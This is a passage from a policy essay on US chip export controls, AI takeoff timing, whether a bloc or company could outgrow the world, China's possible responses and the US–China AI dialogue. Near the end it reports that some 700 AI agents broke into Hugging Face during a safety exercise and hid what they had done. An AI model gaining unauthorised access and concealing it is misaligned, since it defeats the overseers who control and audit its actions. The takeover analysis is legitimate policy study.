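A company may also be short of chips for serving customers rather than for research. Zhipu could have a finished model and too few chips to offer it widely, which would reduce its revenue but wouldn't delay when a Chinese project could begin a takeoff. A shortage of chips can also be hard to tell from a shortage of money. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million, far less than a large cluster costs, although its market value had reached $65 billion by July 2026 and it was planning to raise more capital.

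The unofficial price of H200 servers tripled in the year to October 2026, which is better evidence of a shortage than any statement by executives.

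## Whether a lead would last: timing, catch-up and retaliation

Chip controls can keep an AI takeoff inside one bloc only if the takeoff happens while the bloc still leads China. Supporters therefore have to judge when takeoff will happen, how quickly China could copy it, and what Beijing would do in the meantime.

### Which futures the controls suit

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman tried to separate these assumptions in a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or plateau for a long time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier or would rather imitate later and sell cheap AI to the world. Two possible answers to each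 question give eight worlds. The table summarizes their advice on export controls in the four worlds where China is racing.

| | Copying is hard | Copying is easy |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches superintelligence | Tighten them as far as enforcement allows | Use them to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| AI plateaus | Keep them to slow China, but don't hinder sales of American AI elsewhere | Expect little benefit and possibly some harm |

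In this framework, the ease of copying matters about as much as superintelligence. On the evidence so far, the world is somewhere between the two columns. In mid-2026 Chinese models were only about six months behind American ones, partly because Chinese laboratories had trained on American models' answers, but none had overtaken the leaders.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. A government convinced that superintelligence was a few years away would have had good reason to admit the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, even if that hurt its own chipmakers somewhat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the chip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence first.

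They advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, but to protect against the most dangerous ones and prefer policies they can reverse. By that standard, withholding chips is safer than selling them. Washington can lift a ban in a day, whereas chips already in China will keep working for years. But a ban is not fully reversible either, because customers who move to Huawei may never come back.

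### The case for loosening

Brookings' commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) uses the same framework to argue for looser controls. It appeared in February, two months after President Trump agreed to H200 sales and Sullivan called the decision "nuts." The commentary accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and only the best American chips could produce it. But it argues that scaling, or improving models by adding more weights, data and compute, seemed to have "hit a wall," and that future gains would come from useful products built on models that customers could hardly tell apart. In that case, the controls would mainly shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese companies take their place.

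The claim about scaling now looks wrong. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview two days before the commentary came out. CAISI's ratings imply that the odds of solving a given task rose roughly 14-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Algorithms were improving too, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from extra compute, but they are hard to reconcile with a plateau.

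Continued progress does not mean that superintelligence is near, though. Cunningham and colleagues found no self-sustaining acceleration in AI research in the data they had, so someone could give up the claim about scaling and still expect slow progress.

Even then, the argument for loosening the controls would hold only if copying were easy. Brookings cites GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as evidence that Chinese laboratories can do without American chips. But Zhipu has since reportedly delayed models because it lacks chips, and its later GLM-5.2 did far worse than the best American models on CAISI's private programming test. American chipmakers have also seen little of the expected benefit, because Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying their chips.

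### An early or a late takeoff

Supporters of the controls who expect superintelligence also have to estimate when it will arrive. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top AI companies think model performance will keep rising predictably with compute, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Even Jack Clark's forecast, which gives a 60 percent chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, leaves a 40 percent chance that the controls would have to hold for longer or that such a system never arrives.

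The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028. It thinks that with weak enforcement, the United States would have a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. A delay of two or three years in the takeoff would then erase nearly all of that lead. With strong enforcement, the group thinks the United States could have a large lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or beyond. It concedes that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favor China, which has a big advantage in energy and could by then have many more chips of its own.

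A late takeoff would also make today's chip sales matter less. An H200 sold in 2026 would be nearly worthless by 2034, but a Chinese chipmaker that gained customers because of a ban would have had eight years to use the revenue.

### Whether the leader could outgrow everyone else

If the bloc goes through a takeoff first, China might follow a year later or never catch up. Tom Davidson explores the second possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. He asks whether growing faster than everyone else could by itself give a country a "decisive strategic advantage," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

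Ordinary exponential growth would not be enough. If two economies both grow at 3 percent a year, their relative sizes never change. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do all human work, because a country could then turn its output into more labor, which would produce more output. (He acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.) If an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, its output after time t is

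Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. If one economy starts out twice as large as another, then by the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 1.8-fold, and the ratio between them is 11 to 1. When the larger economy has grown a hundredfold, the ratio is about 100 to 1. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period, but the larger economy might produce almost everything by the end of that period.

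This calculation leaves out trade. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries had the same AI and traded with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of pulling ahead. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that level alone, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

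No country makes everything it needs, so ending trade would be expensive. Davidson gives an example in which output everywhere falls by two-thirds. That would be a catastrophe today, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of performance rising with inference compute, was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. German workers might use American AI to build advanced robots in German factories,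 and those robots would build the next generation there too.

Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending the present chip controls. The German factory would be inside the bloc, so the problem would be Chinese factories, because China's huge industrial base would make it one of the most profitable places to use advanced AI. The bloc would have to bar its companies from some of their most profitable business for years. The H200 licenses show that Washington has been reluctant to do this even with chips.

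Allies might also worry that part of the bloc would later leave them behind. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks a shared ideology or credible commitments could prevent this. In June 2026, however, Washington barred all foreigners, including allies, from Anthropic's best models without warning, which probably made allies more worried.

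A single company might even outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson considers this unlikely. In his example, a company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital. It would have to double that capital every month for nine months to overtake the $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He expects a doubling to take about a year at first. If a company did succeed, the takeoff would stay inside the bloc, but the bloc's governments might not control it.

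Economic dominance could still be temporary. A leader that reached the limits of technology would stop growing, and the others would eventually catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

A leader might also use a short lead to stop others from reaching superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman write that if the United States got there first, it would have to decide whether to do this. They do not say how it would stop them, but Chinese officials will probably consider the possibility well before the United States reaches superintelligence.

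### How China could respond

China's most immediate leverage is its dominance in rare earths, a group of metals used in electric vehicles and advanced weapons. It restricted rare earth exports during the 2025 trade war, then agreed to a truce with the United States that October. According to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, the truce relied on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals.

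Neither country has fully kept to the bargain. In November 2026, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. In June, after the Pentagon added Chinese companies to a blacklist, Beijing banned exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies. China Money Network's *China Counters US Export Controls on Rare Earth and Defense Firms* (2026) notes that one of the ten, MP Materials, runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States. Washington is counting on the company to reduce American dependence on China.

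The November rule on rented chips put more strain on the truce. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that foreign data centers would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi met on friendly terms two days later. The truce lasts until January 10, 2027. After that, China could restrict rare earths again, as Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* points out.

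A rare-earth embargo would probably be too slow to stop a takeoff that had already begun. The chips would already be in place, and a software explosion might be over before shortages affected many data centers. The threat of an embargo matters more before a takeoff, because it makes American officials reluctant to tighten the controls. In November Trump said the United States would have "everything that we need" in rare earths within ten months, which seems optimistic because the country has only one active rare-earth mine.

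Taiwan gives Beijing a far more drastic option, because the bloc depends on TSMC's plants there and China claims the island. A war or blockade that stopped production would damage America's supply of AI chips much more than China's, because the controls have already cut China off from most of that supply. The controls therefore remove one reason for Beijing to leave TSMC alone. That reason is probably minor compared with the risk of war with the United States and the loss of foreign trade.

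Even the loss of TSMC would not quickly eliminate the American lead in compute. Suppose production in Taiwan had stopped at the end of 2025 and the only AI chips added anywhere in 2026 were the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. The ratio of American to Chinese compute would have fallen from 8:1 to about 5:1 by the end of 2026, whereas it might otherwise have risen to 16:1. That would still be a considerable advantage in a takeoff that ran on existing chips, but the loss of TSMC would severely damage the American position in a contest lasting five or ten years.

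Espionage is much cheaper than war, and stolen weights become more valuable as chips become scarcer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts sabotage as well. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival were building an AI system that could leave a great power defenseless, that power would spy on the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil the training runs, and bomb the data centers if necessary. Because each side could do this to the other, neither could safely try to gain sole control of superintelligence. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. They also support strict controls on AI chips, largely to keep them away from terrorists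 and rogue states.

If this argument is right, confinement undermines itself, because Beijing would have more reason to attack as the bloc came closer to succeeding. But the threat may not work reliably. China would have to notice the takeoff in time, and a sudden improvement in a laboratory's algorithms is much harder to see than a missile launch. American compute is spread across several companies and many sites, and a project with good backups could recover from an attack. Bombing data centers in the United States would also risk nuclear war. Cyberattacks are more plausible, since the attacker could deny them and try again. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect sabotage, but weaker reason to expect the threat to keep both sides from racing.

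The long lead that supporters want for safety could provoke China more than the current short one. A country that is six months behind can hope to catch up by ordinary means, but one that is two years behind and losing ground may decide that sabotage is its only chance.

### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the leader has time to be careful. Sullivan and Feldman agree that a United States with no close rival could more comfortably slow its own progress until safety measures caught up. Anthropic adds that a stronger position would help in safety talks with China.

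A lead over China gives an American company time only if its American competitors slow down too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had nearly equal amounts of compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI paused for six months, Google DeepMind would probably pass it well before any Chinese laboratory did. To use the national lead for safety, the government would have to make all the leading American companies slow down together, and chip controls give it no power to do so.

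A shrinking lead can also discourage caution. An official who expects the lead to be gone by 2030 has a reason to want the takeoff before then, because each month of delay would use up part of an advantage that the United States might not be able to rebuild.

Critics of denial think it makes the race more dangerous by feeding mistrust. Beijing says the United States is abusing export controls to hold back Chinese industry. The November rule "runs counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides," a Foreign Ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China also says it wants to cooperate on AI risk. At their November meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military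 Situations* (2026).

The mistrust argument is plausible but hard to test. China was building its own chip industry years before the American controls, so the controls did not create the rivalry, though they could still affect how hard China races. Sullivan and Feldman think this depends partly on how quickly Beijing believes AI is progressing. If the United States openly tried to keep superintelligence for itself, that would suggest to Beijing that superintelligence was near and worth having.

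They also think a restraint agreement might be more viable if AI breakthroughs were easy to copy, because both governments would fear their spread to terrorists and rogue states. If copying were hard, each country would have more to gain by breaking the agreement and racing ahead. Effective chip controls make copying harder, so they could also make an agreement less viable. But some tools for enforcing the controls, such as chip registers and location checks, could help inspectors verify an agreement. These tools would be less useful once China made most of its own chips, unless it let inspectors count those too.

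The AI Futures Project thinks Washington should choose between using good relations with China to negotiate a treaty on AI development and taking a hard line by enforcing the controls properly. American policy in 2026 mixed the two approaches. The administration opened the way to H200 sales in January, agreed to a dialogue on AI in September and restricted rented chips in November.

### The US–China dialogue

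Washington has kept chip export controls out of its AI safety talks with Beijing. On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, but the two sides did not discuss export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

The two governments announced an agreement later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical. The agreement establishes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the US side's wording," according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

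Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up the channel, each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computer systems in either country. Something similar had already happened inside the United States, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done.

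On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision involving AI and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

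As of the summit, the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore the alert channel, and it remained unclear what the channel would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Nothing the two governments have announced would restrain a takeoff. A laboratory could hand all its research over to AI without breaking any of these commitments, and it is not clear that anyone would have to tell the other government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He notes that China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks on cooperation. By that reasoning, a longer American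 lead might make Beijing more willing to bargain, unless Beijing chose sabotage instead.

The talks have not tested whether a lead gives Washington leverage over AI safety. As far as is publicly known, Washington has never offered to ease the chip controls in return for limits on Chinese AI development. Beijing evidently wants the controls loosened, which gives Washington something to bargain with, but so far Washington has mostly used that leverage to get rare earths.
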